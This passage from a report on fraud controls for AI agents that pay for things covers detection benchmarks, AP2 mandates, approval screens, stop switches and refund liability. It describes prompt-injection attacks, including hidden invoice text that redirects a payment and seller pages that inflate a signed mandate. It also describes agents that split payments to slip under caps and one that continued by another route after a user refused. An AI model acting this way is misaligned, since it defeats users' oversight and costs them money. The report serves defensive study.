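| Purchase outside the agent's field | 0.03 |
| Overcharging | 0.03 |
| Switching between payees | 0.00 |
| Fee for nothing | 0.00 |

The system detected eight of the 20 types no better than chance. Its two perfect results are also less impressive than they look. One came from an identity check that only tests whether two values are equal. The other was for sellers who provoke repeat payments, which the system caught because it flags duplicate charges. It also flagged 410 of 411 sessions in which an agent paid twice by accident. Flagging duplicates would still be useful to a user who wants the money back. It might have caught the extra hotel bookings in Lisbon, provided all three bookings carried the same identifier for the user's one request.

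Fixed rules can stop several of the frauds that the system missed. It flagged only 6% of payee substitutions, in which the money goes to the wrong account, but an allowlist could stop these. A category limit could block purchases outside the agent's field. The system also missed 10% of payments over the agent's limit, but an enforced cap would refuse all such payments. It missed about half the split payments, which a cap on the whole task would have contained.

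Detectors that read the agents' stated reasons flagged 72% of the sessions in which an agent planned to evade a control, while those given only payment details flagged none. Existing tools did worse. The security scanner garak flagged none of the four types of fraud that an agent's reasoning might reveal, because it looks for attempts to persuade a model to break its rules, and an agent planning to split a payment uses ordinary language. An AI model acting as a judge caught 26% of these frauds on average but also flagged 13.3% of honest sessions. The reasoning test contained only 51 distinct texts, so other wording might give different results.

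Overall, the system caught 26% of frauds when it could flag up to 1% of clean sessions, 44% when the limit was 5% or 10%, and 69% when it was 20%. Suppose a million sessions include 1,000 frauds and the system flags as many clean sessions as its limit allows. Raising the limit from 1% to 20% would catch 430 more frauds but flag 189,810 more clean sessions, or about 441 for each extra fraud. Having a person review them would cost far more than the payments are worth, since the median payment was less than a cent.

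A faulty test doesn't seem to explain the poor results, because the benchmark correctly ranked five detectors whose relative strengths were already known. But each type of fraud had only 23 to 46 cases, so any one result could be off by about 19 percentage points. For example, the system flagged only four of the 37 sessions with too many rapid payments, which could easily be chance.

The attacks were also fixed in advance, so no attacker changed tactics after getting caught. x402 payments are irreversible and made before delivery, so some of the results may not apply to card payments. Srivastava and Paul wrote both the attacks and the detectors, but they published the data and code, and eight failures out of 20 is a poor result for their own product.

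### When a genuine seller charges too much

Overcharging is hard to detect because the seller is genuine and the agent meant to pay it. In the benchmark, dishonest sellers added between 15% and 70% to their quoted prices. Honest sellers' prices also changed, so the threshold ended up at 45% above the quote. Lowering it to catch more overcharging would have meant refusing roughly a fifth of legitimate purchases.

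With that threshold, a hotel could quote $400 and charge $580 without raising an alert. The user's $400 cap would block that payment, but not a $390 charge for a room quoted at $300. If the seller had committed to a price, a payment program could catch the overcharge by comparing the charge with the quote. Srivastava and Paul expect this comparison to work better in checkout systems that attach the quote to the order, but they had no agent payments from such a system to test. A record of what the seller charges other buyers would also help, especially if the quote itself is too high.

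Sellers can also gain by influencing which product the agent picks. In the mock shop, Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description, and in a quarter of the experiments this significantly increased the product's share of purchases. If a rewritten description leads an agent to buy an overpriced watch, the agent still pays the advertised price to a genuine shop, so there is nothing in the payment for a score to flag.

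Clearer instructions can make the agent itself more careful. With ordinary instructions, a 10% price cut raised Claude Sonnet 4's odds of choosing a product by about 20%. When the model was told that the user was price-sensitive and that position on the page should not matter, the same cut raised the odds by 81%.

If a seller charges the full price for a premium service but delivers a cheaper version, the payment itself looks normal, so somebody has to check what was delivered.

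### Combining a score with a mandate

A mandate check and a score can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Ogunsusi (2026), in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, tested a system that combines them. It rejects payments that clearly break the agent's permissions, sends those that look risky to review, and approves the rest. Ogunsusi works on credit and fraud risk at American Express but used a public set of about 1.3 million synthetic card payments, and added 1,422 simulated agents and 12,317 attacks.

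The system rejected every payment outside the agent's permitted scope and every misuse of delegated authority. This is largely expected, since the simulation labels these payments as forbidden and a rule rejects forbidden payments. Compromised agents, which had valid credentials, were harder to stop. The system approved 27.29% of their payments and sent nearly all the others to review.

On ordinary card fraud in the same data, it approved 35% of fraudulent payments and flagged 1.03% of legitimate ones. About one payment in 170 was fraudulent, so it flagged fewer than three legitimate payments for each fraud it caught. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, it would flag about 16 legitimate payments for each fraud caught.

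Past behaviour improved detection much more than details about the agent did. In Ogunsusi's test, adding past behaviour raised the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alerts that are correct, from 52% to 67%, and adding the agent's details raised it to 69%. But the payments imitated those of human cardholders, and the agents' details were added afterwards, so we can't tell from this test how useful such details would be for real agents.

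The detectors in Agentic Commerce Bench also combined rules with scores. They flagged only 38% of sessions in which an agent followed an injected instruction. Ogunsusi's system detected 72% of payments by compromised agents, but the two figures aren't comparable because the attacks and false-positive rates were different. Neither test used real payments by agents. Stripe and Visa can try their new signals on live purchases, but the 32% average reduction in fraud that Stripe advertises for its scoring product isn't specific to agents.

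Checking the mandate first makes sense because a payment that breaks it needs no score. Scoring can then flag unusual payments among those the mandate allows, such as when an office agent suddenly orders ten times its normal amount of ink from an approved supplier. A high score doesn't prove that the agent has been hijacked, since the office may have bought new printers. To find out, the bank has to ask someone who knows what the office needs.

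## When should a person have to approve?

Step-up approval means asking a person to confirm a payment that meets a risk condition, such as a high anomaly score, a large amount or a new payee. The bank usually asks the person who has just entered the payment, but when an agent pays, the bank has to ask a user who may not know about the payment until the request arrives.

### Strong authentication in Europe

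European payment rules require strong customer authentication for most electronic payments. The payer has to supply at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know (such as a PIN), something they have (such as a registered phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). For a remote payment, the check must also produce a code that works only for the amount and payee the payer specified. This requirement, called dynamic linking, prevents a thief who intercepts the code from using it to pay someone else.

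Banks may skip the check for some payments, including small or recurring ones, payments to payees the customer has marked as trusted, and remote payments that look low-risk.

3-D Secure is the card networks' system for making this check during an online purchase. The shop sends details of the purchase and the customer's device to the issuer. If the risk looks low, the issuer approves the purchase without asking the customer anything. Otherwise it asks them to confirm, typically in the banking app or with a code sent by text message.

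A bank may ask the user to approve purchases more often when an agent makes them, because the agent's device gives the bank less information about the customer. The request is still useful if only the user can answer it. An agent that can read the user's text messages or operate the banking app can approve the purchase itself, and the bank will then record an approval that the user never gave.

The latest European figures, in the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, run to the end of 2024. For card payments within the European Economic Area, the fraud rate without strong authentication was twice the rate with it. For card payments to merchants whose banks were outside the area, where the law may not require strong authentication, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments. This was not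 an experiment, and the two groups of payments differ in other ways. But several of the exemptions from strong authentication are for payments that should be safer anyway, so strong authentication probably explains some of the difference.

Credit transfers show the opposite pattern, with more fraud among the payments that had the check. The EBA and ECB say this is because banks apply the check mainly to larger or riskier transfers and skip it for ones that attract little fraud, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts.

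The check also does nothing to stop the main kind of transfer fraud, in which criminals manipulate the payer. This accounted for 74% of the money lost to fraudulent transfers in 2024, up from 65% in 2023. Authentication proves who approved a payment, but not that they understood it. The EBA (2025) said that strong authentication still worked against the frauds it was designed for, and that manipulation would need other methods.

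### Warnings with a way out

One such method is to warn the payer. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, tested several kinds of warning on British adults using a mock banking app. Each participant received three payment requests: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop for sale on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One was fraudulent and contained clues, and participants had an incentive to pay the genuine requests and refuse the fake one. Nearly 9,000 people completed all three.

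With an app much like those banks already used, 22% of participants made the fraudulent payment. This fell to about 18% when the app added text about how much they could lose and what other people do. Showing warnings only for risky payments made no significant difference on its own. But when the researchers combined those warnings with prominent buttons to cancel the payment or save it for later, only 4% made the fraudulent payment.

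The added text also no longer made a significant difference when the fraud came third, whereas the version with risk-based warnings and buttons cut fraud by 94% at that point. Someone supervising an agent may see three requests in a morning, so the effect of added text could wear off that quickly.

The buttons also reduced the share of genuine requests that participants paid, from 57% to 50%. If the same percentages applied where one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, people would abandon about 390 honest payments for each fraud they avoided. If the bank showed the buttons only for payments that a detector had flagged, and 14 of every 15 flagged payments were honest, that number would fall to five or six. The buttons therefore belong on requests that there is already a reason to suspect.

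These calculations are rough, because participants knew that some requests might be fake, which probably made them more suspicious of every request. They also had no scammer on the phone telling them which button to press. The body that set Britain's open-banking standards, itself funded by the largest banks, paid for the study.

### Asking someone the scammer hasn't reached

India has proposed requiring a "trusted person" to approve a customer's large transfers, which addresses the coaching problem. This person hasn't been talking to the scammer, so they have a better chance of noticing that the story is strange. The rule is still a draft, so there are no results to judge it by.

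An agent's user is in much the same position as the trusted person, since a forged page that deceived the agent hasn't deceived the user. But this independence is easy to lose. A woman asked to approve her father's transfer can phone him and ask what it is for, whereas a user who asks the agent will only get an answer based on the forged page.

### How AP2 records an approval

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is the most detailed public design for recording a user's approval of an agent's purchase. Google published the first version in 2025, mainly for purchases that the user approves as they happen. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases made while the user is away.

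AP2 uses two mandates. A checkout mandate shows the seller what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment firms what it may pay. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out both kinds of purchase. Here is the first, applied to a hotel room:

1. The agent chooses a room, and the hotel signs a record of the room, the date and the price.
2. The agent selects a payment method from a credential provider, the firm that supplies the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet.
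3. The agent drafts the two mandates.
4. A separate approval screen shows them to the user, who confirms with a fingerprint, for example. The software behind the screen then signs the mandates.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The hotel compares the checkout mandate with the record it signed, then takes the payment. The agent receives signed receipts.

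Both mandates contain a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the hotel's record. If anyone changes the price or the room, the code no longer matches and the payment fails. This works roughly like dynamic linking for a bank transfer, but it covers the goods as well as the amount and payee.

When the user is away, the order changes:

1. Before leaving, the user approves "open" mandates on the same kind of screen. These contain limits instead of a finished purchase, such as one night in Lisbon for up to $400. They also identify the agent's cryptographic key, so that no other agent can use them.
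2. The agent finds a room and gets the hotel's signed record.
3. The agent writes "closed" mandates for that particular room and signs them with its own key.
4. The credential provider and the hotel each receive the relevant open and closed mandates. They check the signatures and whether the purchase is within the user's limits.
5. If it is, the payment goes ahead as before.

If the seller or the credential provider can't tell whether the purchase meets a condition, it can return an error and bring the user back to approve the final purchase.

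AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids using a language model to run the approval screen. The agent can propose a purchase, but ordinary program code must check that it is within the limits. The protocol also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

Under the protocol, agents are not supposed to present another open mandate until they receive a rejection of the last one. In Lisbon, the first booking site sent no confirmation, so an agent following this rule would have waited instead of trying a second site. An agent that ignored the rule could still book twice unless somebody else checked. A hotel can't see what the agent booked elsewhere, so the credential provider, which issues the payment tokens, is better placed to check.

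### A valid signature on the wrong limits

AP2 protects a mandate after the user signs it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens before signing. Its main finding is that valid signatures don't show that a purchase matches the user's intent if someone manipulated the information that shaped it. The signature covers the limits in the mandate, but the agent may have drafted those limits after reading product pages, price quotes and messages from a dishonest seller.

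In one demonstration, a user wanted a camera for no more than $50. The mandate the user signed allowed $80 and did not restrict who could receive the money. An $80 payment would pass every later check because it was within the signed limits. The scenario assumes that the user accepts the seller's explanation for the higher limit, and the researchers did not test how many real users would.

The proposed defences mostly take decisions away from the agent. A seller's page may list a price or a fee, but nothing on it should be able to raise the user's maximum or remove a restriction. A fixed program outside the model should decide when to consult the user, and developers should record every change to its rules. The approval screen should reject a maximum above the user's limit and sign exactly what it displayed.

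That last program must get the user's limit from somewhere other than the agent. The simplest way is for the user to type "$50" into the approval screen. If the agent fills in the number and the user only confirms it, there is no independent number to compare it with.

A similar problem affects the risk information that travels with a payment. If the agent can report that a purchase is low-risk, or that the user has already passed an extra check, the bank may believe the report and never ask the user to approve the purchase. Aviv and colleagues recommend that payment firms accept such information only if an authorised source has signed it.

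Researchers catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high-risk. No complete public deployment existed, so they built their own system to test. Their results show that these failures can happen, but not how often they would in a commercial service.

### Do users read the requests?

Even an accurate approval screen is little use if the user taps "approve" without reading it. Direct measurements of how often this happens with agents' payments are hard to find. The closest evidence is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), a study of 113 Americans who did not work in software.

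Participants supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven went beyond them, and included buying $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass. One group had to approve every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. A third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

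| | Approve everything | AI model screens first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| $12 insurance approved when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| $25 lounge pass approved when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |

The AI model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, but they approved almost half of them.

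People who set their own rules mostly postponed the decision. For spending money, 31 of 35 chose "ask", and they usually agreed when the assistant asked. Participants in all three groups still reported feeling in control.

Some participants who approved the lounge pass may have read the request and liked the idea, especially as they weren't spending their own money. But the group that approved everything spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each, which is time to read a sentence but not to check a payee. The third group's high rate also calls for some caution, because its members saw only the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about, and Yan recruited some of them later than the other groups.

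Software developers have used agents like this for longer, and many have stopped looking at the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports involving agents and computer files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without explaining its effect. Because the paper covers only incidents, it can't show how common either problem is among all users.

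*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A system that relaxes its checks after 50 approvals in a row may therefore be responding to inattention. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. If a user refuses to pay a guesthouse by card, the payment program should also block the agent from paying it by bank transfer.

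### Asking less often

Designers have tried to reduce the number of approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The user can approve a plan instead of each step, or the agent can act freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do little harm. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut approval requests in its coding tool Claude Code by 84%. For payments, a spending cap and an allowlist can also reduce requests. The agent can buy ink from an approved supplier without asking, because the most it can waste is the cap.

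Many products don't offer anything this precise. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), commercial agents often have only one alternative to frequent approval requests, an AI reviewer that users can barely control.

When a system asks for approval less often, it relies more on the rules that decide what needs approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates attacks on an approver who becomes more likely to say yes with each new request. When the system asked only about amounts and new payees, most successful attacks used actions it allowed without asking. Step-up approval therefore also needs a limit on the total, because splitting a payment into small pieces always worked in the simulation without such a limit and never worked with one.

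### What does a review cost?

Human review is also too expensive for very small payments. In Agentic Commerce Bench, the artificial payment data described earlier, the median payment was $0.007. Srivastava and Paul assumed that a person's review costs $1, or 143 times as much as that payment. Even if a review cost ten cents, running the fraud detectors would cost 1.3 times the total value of the payments.

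In the next table, a review still costs $1 but the payment size varies. Total cost includes reviews and the fraud that the detectors miss.

| Median payment | Total cost per $1 of payments |
|---|---|
| $0.007 | $7.20 |
| $0.05 | $1.20 |
| $0.50 | $0.30 |
| $5 | $0.22 |

Missed fraud costs about 21 cents per dollar of payments, whatever the payment size. The rest of the cost comes from reviews, and it falls per dollar in proportion as payments grow. Total cost equals the value of the payments when the median payment is roughly five cents. Reviews add only about a cent per dollar for payments of a few dollars.

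This is a generous definition of breaking even, because a control that costs as much as all the payments it protects is not worth having. Attacks also made up more than a fifth of the test sessions, far more than a real payment system would see. If one session in 1,000 were fraudulent, and the detectors still flagged 6.5% of clean sessions and caught 44% of frauds, people would have to review about 149 sessions for each fraud caught. At $1 per review, catching one fraud would cost about $149, which makes sense for a $400 hotel booking but not for a $5 purchase.

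Srivastava and Paul conclude that, for tiny payments, a person should review the agent once enough evidence has built up, instead of reviewing each payment. An agent making a hundred one-cent purchases a minute spends $1,440 a day, and a $1 daily review of its records would cost less than 0.1% of that.

Users aren't paid to approve their own agents' payments, but their time still has value. At $20 an hour, the eight seconds that Yan's participants spent on each decision are worth about four cents, which is negligible next to the price of a hotel room but six times the median payment in the benchmark.

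### Payments, payees, tasks and limits

A person can approve each payment, each new payee, each task or each change to the agent's limits. Suppose an office agent places ten orders a month with three suppliers, and the office manager draws up one shopping list a month.

| What the manager approves | Approvals in the first year | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Each payment | 120 | Nothing |
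| Each new payee | 3 | Buy anything from those suppliers, up to its cap |
| Each monthly list | 12 | Choose products and prices within the list's limits |
| Each change of limits | 1 at the start, then 1 per change | Anything within the limits |

It is best to require a person's approval only for payments that are unusually large or hard to reverse. A manager who has to approve every payment will probably approve a bad ink order after 119 routine ones.

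Approving payees takes much less effort, but the European figures suggest that it isn't enough alone, so payments to approved payees still need a cap. When a customer uses strong authentication to put a payee on a trusted list, the bank can skip the check for later transfers. Those transfers had a higher fraud rate than credit transfers overall. The EBA and ECB don't explain why, but scammers may be persuading victims to add the scammers' accounts to the list.

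Task approval suits one-off purchases such as the Lisbon hotel, because the user knows what they want before the agent starts. AP2's open mandates work this way. As with caps, the limits have to cover the whole task. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, a $400 booking that would be fine on its own is a problem if the agent has already made one.

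A person should always have to approve a higher cap, a new payment method or a longer expiry date, because a mistake in any of these can affect every payment that follows.

For most agents, it makes sense for the user to approve the limits at the start of a task, any payee outside them, and any change to them. It also makes sense for the user to approve each payment that is large enough that they would mind losing the money. An agent that buys data for a cent at a time should ask for approval to add money to its wallet, but never for individual purchases.

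### What should the approval screen show?

The approval screen should show the consequences of saying yes, in figures the user can check. Aviv and colleagues recommend showing the exact maximum amount instead of a general description of the price range, and stating clearly when the payee is unrestricted. "Up to $80, payable to anyone" is harder to approve by accident than "camera purchase, with checkout allowance".

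Suppose the Lisbon agent finds an unverified guesthouse at 3 a.m., and the user sees the request at seven. The screen could show:

- the user's original request, in their own words: one room in Lisbon for one night, up to $400
- the proposed payment: $390 including city tax, by bank transfer, to the company name registered for that account
- what differs from the request or the usual rules: nobody has verified this seller, and the bank may not be able to recover the money
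- other bookings for the same task, including any that are still awaiting confirmation
- any later charges that the user would be agreeing to

The payment program should take these facts from the bank, the seller's signed record and its own log. It can include the agent's reasons for choosing the guesthouse, but should label them as the agent's.

The buttons to refuse and to decide later should be as easy to find as the approve button. If the user chooses to decide later, the screen should show how long the offer lasts, and the payment should lapse if they haven't approved it by then.

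## Who can stop the agent, and who pays when it goes wrong?

An approval screen doesn't help once an agent has made three unwanted hotel bookings overnight and is looking for a fourth. The user has to stop the agent, then find out how much money they will get back and who bears the rest of the loss.

### Freezing the card or cancelling the token

A card freeze is usually the quickest way to stop an agent that pays by card. The user taps a button in the banking app, and the issuer declines new purchases until the user lifts the freeze. Purchases the issuer has already approved normally still go through, and many issuers let subscriptions continue. If the agent and the user share a card, the freeze also blocks the user's own new purchases.

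If an agent has its own credential, that credential can be cancelled without affecting anything else. For example, a card issuer can cancel the agent's token while the user's card keeps working. A user who gave the agent their ordinary bank password has to change it, which also cuts off every other service that relies on it. Credentials that expire automatically are safer still, because the user doesn't have to remember to cancel them. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators may want agents to present tokens that work only for a limited time and purpose.

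Both methods depend on somebody noticing the problem. A hijacked agent can spend thousands of dollars while the user opens the app and finds the button, unless a spending cap stops it first. The payment program can react faster. For example, it could suspend an agent that pays twice for one task until a person restarts it.

Hogan Lovells' *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers* recommends kill switches that firms can activate quickly and announce across the industry when agent purchases surge. But a switch that stops every agent from one provider also stops thousands that are working properly, so firms would need good evidence before using it.

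### India's Stop Switch

The Reserve Bank of India's November draft would give bank customers a single "Stop Switch" that stops most money from leaving an account. Once a customer activates it, the bank blocks new payments by the customer, new mandates and standing instructions. It also refuses to register the account with another app on UPI, India's instant payment system, as MK reports. Money can still come in, and the bank can still collect loan instalments and charges. Recurring mandates the customer set up earlier keep running.

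Leaving existing mandates in place makes sense for a person, who may want to block a thief without missing an insurance premium. Whether the switch stops an agent depends on how the agent pays. If the agent logs in and sends each payment itself, the switch should stop it, because each payment is a new debit in the customer's name.

Suppose instead that the user gave the agent's provider a recurring mandate, and the provider collects money from the bank account whenever the agent buys something. The mandate existed before the user pressed the switch, so the provider could keep collecting up to ₹15,000 at a time without a further check. Subscriptions the agent signed up for last month would continue too.

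A Stop Switch for agents should therefore show the user every existing mandate, mark those that an agent created or uses, and suspend the marked ones by default. The user could then restore any that cover important payments.

Under the draft, lifting the switch requires authentication at least as strong as activating it did. If an ordinary login is enough to activate the switch, an agent that has that login could turn payments back on. An agent should be easy to stop, but restarting it should require a login it doesn't have.

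### Everything that has to stop

To stop an agent completely, the user or the firms involved have to deal with all of the following:

- **New payment requests.** The payment program should refuse these first, because that works immediately on every payment method it controls.
- **Card tokens, bank logins and open-banking permissions.** Each issuer or bank has to cancel its own.
- **Wallet keys.** A wallet service can shut the agent out. If the agent held the key itself, somebody may have copied it, and nobody can cancel a copied blockchain key. The user has to move the remaining money to a new wallet.
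- **Signed mandates that haven't expired.** Every firm that might accept one has to know that the user has withdrawn it.
- **Subscriptions and free trials.** The user has to cancel these with each seller.
- **Credentials that create other credentials**, such as permission to open new AWS sessions.
- **The agent itself**, including parallel copies and scheduled tasks.
- **Payments in progress.** These include approved card purchases that the shop hasn't captured, bank transfers on hold or scheduled for later, and orders that haven't shipped.

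Shutting down only the agent would still let a thief use a copied token. It could also leave bookings that nobody knows about, so the user needs the payment program's log to find them. Each payment in progress can be stopped only until its own deadline, such as capture for a card purchase or the end of a hold for a bank transfer. After that, the user has to try to get the money back.

### Getting the money back

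Cards offer the best chance of getting the money back. The user disputes the charge, and their bank (the issuer) checks whether the complaint fits the card network's accepted grounds, such as use by a thief, goods that never arrived or a duplicate charge. If it does, the issuer claims the money from the shop's bank (the acquirer). The shop can accept the claim or contest it with evidence such as proof of delivery. If the banks can't agree, the network decides.

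None of those grounds clearly fits the Lisbon bookings. Three hotels each held a room and charged for it once, so the user's complaint is about the agent. Shoppers also have different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase on a credit card than on a debit card, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

To recover a bank transfer, the user's bank asks the receiving bank to return whatever money is left. In Britain, sending firms recovered 16% of the value of authorised push payment (APP) fraud claims that qualified for a refund, and recovered nothing in 72% of those claims, according to Frontier Economics. The figures cover only the period after October 2024, so they can't show whether recovery has improved.

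With x402 and similar systems, the user has no card issuer to ask for a chargeback. Only the seller can refund the payment, and a fraudulent seller won't do so.

### Britain's refund rule

Because so little of the money is recovered, someone has to bear most of the losses. Deciding who bears them can also reduce fraud, since a bank that must refund victims saves money by preventing it. Liability is therefore also a control. It works by giving firms a financial incentive, so it doesn't depend on the payer being slow, predictable or open to persuasion.

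Since October 7, 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most victims of APP fraud over Faster Payments, normally within five business days and up to £85,000 a claim. They can deduct up to £100. The firm that received the money pays half the refund. The rule protects individuals, charities and very small businesses, but excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and disputes about the quality of genuine goods. Firms can also refuse to refund customers who were too careless, unless they were vulnerable.

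Before that, many large banks followed a voluntary code. In 2023, firms following the code refunded 68% of what their customers lost to APP fraud, while most other firms refunded 17%. The firms that received the payments generally paid nothing.

The regulator commissioned Frontier to evaluate the change. Frontier compared April to December 2023 with the year from October 2024. It left out the months in between, when firms already knew the final rules and may have been preparing. The data came from firms that handle about 95% of Faster Payments.

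Frontier counted each scam on the date it happened and adjusted for the usual summer peak. Because victims often report late, its loss figures include only scams reported within six months. The analysis had no comparison group.

On this measure, losses fell by 21%, or £73 million a year. They also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent, so a drop in payments doesn't explain the change. The number of cases fell by about 34,800 a year. Scam payments became more frequent again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in scams involving smaller sums. The six-month limit leaves out many investment scams, which victims may take 18 months on average to report.

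### Did the refund rule cause the fall?

The best evidence that the rule mattered is that fraud fell most at the firms with the most to lose. The five firms that had received the most fraud, relative to their payments, cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%, and some didn't cut it at all.

This pattern is consistent with the incentive having worked, but firms with unusually bad figures in one period also tend to have more typical figures in the next. Some of these firms had weak controls and were improving them anyway. Banks also gained the power to delay suspicious payments that October, and the last firms without name checks were introducing them.

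Interviews suggest the refund rule had a real effect. One firm outside the voluntary code said its new exposure to refund costs led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. The firm added machine-learning models, holds on risky payments, checks on incoming money and clearer warnings, and its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms with higher refund rates before the rule said it sped up their existing plans. Across the industry, the most common changes were better monitoring of payments and customers, and more use of outside fraud tools.

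Frontier concludes that the rule was a major cause of the fall, though possibly not the only one. The Payment Systems Regulator attributes the whole £73 million to its policy, but the evaluation can't establish that.

The benefits look smaller after costs, because firms spent more on preventing fraud and handling claims. Total refunds stayed about the same, since losses fell but the share that firms refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

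| | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in APP fraud losses | 73 |
| Extra costs for firms | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **17 to 29** |
| Further fall, if late-reported scams fell at the same rate | 18 |
| Rise in international APP fraud, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit after both adjustments** | **−4 to 8** |

APP fraud losses on international payments, which the refund rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025 after several stable years. This suggests that some criminals switched to payments abroad. APP fraud through cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but it was already growing in 2023. Frontier still thinks the rule has probably done more good than harm, since APP fraud might have grown without it.

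The evaluation measures a refund policy, so it can't show whether the monitoring, the warnings or the holds had the largest effect. The payments were also made by people, not AI agents.

The receiving bank's half of the incentive should still carry over to agents with little change. A criminal needs an account to receive the money whether a person or an agent sends it, so a receiving bank that pays half the refund has the same reason to close that account. This works only if payments by agents qualify for refunds, which is far from certain.

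### When the agent had permission

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, gives the example of a very small business that lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays without the owner seeing the request.

Suppose the invoice was for just under £1,000. If the payment counts as unauthorised, the business's bank refunds it. If it counts as APP fraud, the business gets back at least about £900, and the two banks share the cost. If it counts as neither, the business bears the loss, less any money recovered, which would be about £160 at the average recovery rate.

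The bank can argue that the owner authorised the payment, because British law lets a payer consent in advance. The owner can reply that permission to pay invoices didn't include paying a criminal who had hidden instructions in one. The answer may depend on how broad the permission was. An agent with permission to pay existing suppliers at verified accounts has clearly exceeded it by paying a new account. If the owner let the agent choose whom to pay, the bank has a better case. An allowlist of approved accounts therefore helps the owner by blocking most such payments and by showing what the owner agreed to.

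The refund rule for authorised push payment (APP) fraud is also an awkward fit, because it requires a fraudster to manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer, and here the fraudster deceived software. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects regulators will need to extend the rule to cover manipulated agents. Freshfields (2026), another law firm, also looks to the APP rules as a possible guide.

Even an extended rule wouldn't help when the agent simply makes a mistake. Nobody deceived the agent that booked three hotels, so the user couldn't claim a refund for a scam. They would instead have to show that the second and third payments were unauthorised, or make a claim against whoever supplied the agent.

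US law raises a similar problem. Under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a transfer generally isn't unauthorised if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that the person no longer had permission. It is unclear whether an AI agent, or the company running it, counts as such a person. If either does, telling the bank to stop the agent would have a legal effect as well as a practical one, because the agent's later payments would be unauthorised.

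An AI agent can't pay for its own mistakes because current US law doesn't allow anyone to hold software legally responsible, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial lawyers expect questions about legal responsibility to reach the courts.

### "My agent did it"

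Users can also lie. Someone who stayed in the Lisbon hotel could tell the bank that the agent booked it without permission. Hogan Lovells warns that a payment firm with no evidence that the customer authorised the purchase may have to refund them, even when the seller delivered. Agents could automate this abuse by repeatedly placing orders, filing complaints and claiming refunds.

The British figures are only partly reassuring. Firms rejected 0.5% of APP claims by value because they concluded that the customer was lying, but that counts only the cases they could prove, and a few firms suspected that false claims had risen. Someone who falsely claims to have been scammed has to invent a scammer, whereas an agent's user can blame software that really did make the payment.

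Some disputes will be honest disagreements. A user who asked for "a nice hotel near the centre" may believe that a room 20 minutes away wasn't what they authorised. Wagman (2026) makes the related point in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that letting an agent spend money doesn't amount to letting it exercise judgement.

### Who wants whom to pay

Large US banks have mostly kept outside agents away or made customers responsible for them. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make payments on its platforms, though customers can still share read-only data with some providers. Bank of America is restricting access while it works out who is liable, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase also plans to block agents. US banks also worry that agents might move customers' idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest (Albu, 2026, *Citi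 and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*).

In November, Citi changed its terms so that anything an outside agent does counts as the customer's own act, even if somebody has hacked the agent. PNC and Citizens made similar changes, according to 송's *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (2026). Wells Fargo also told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026).

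These terms may not settle the matter, because customers can't sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Regulators are examining whether banks are treating customers unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

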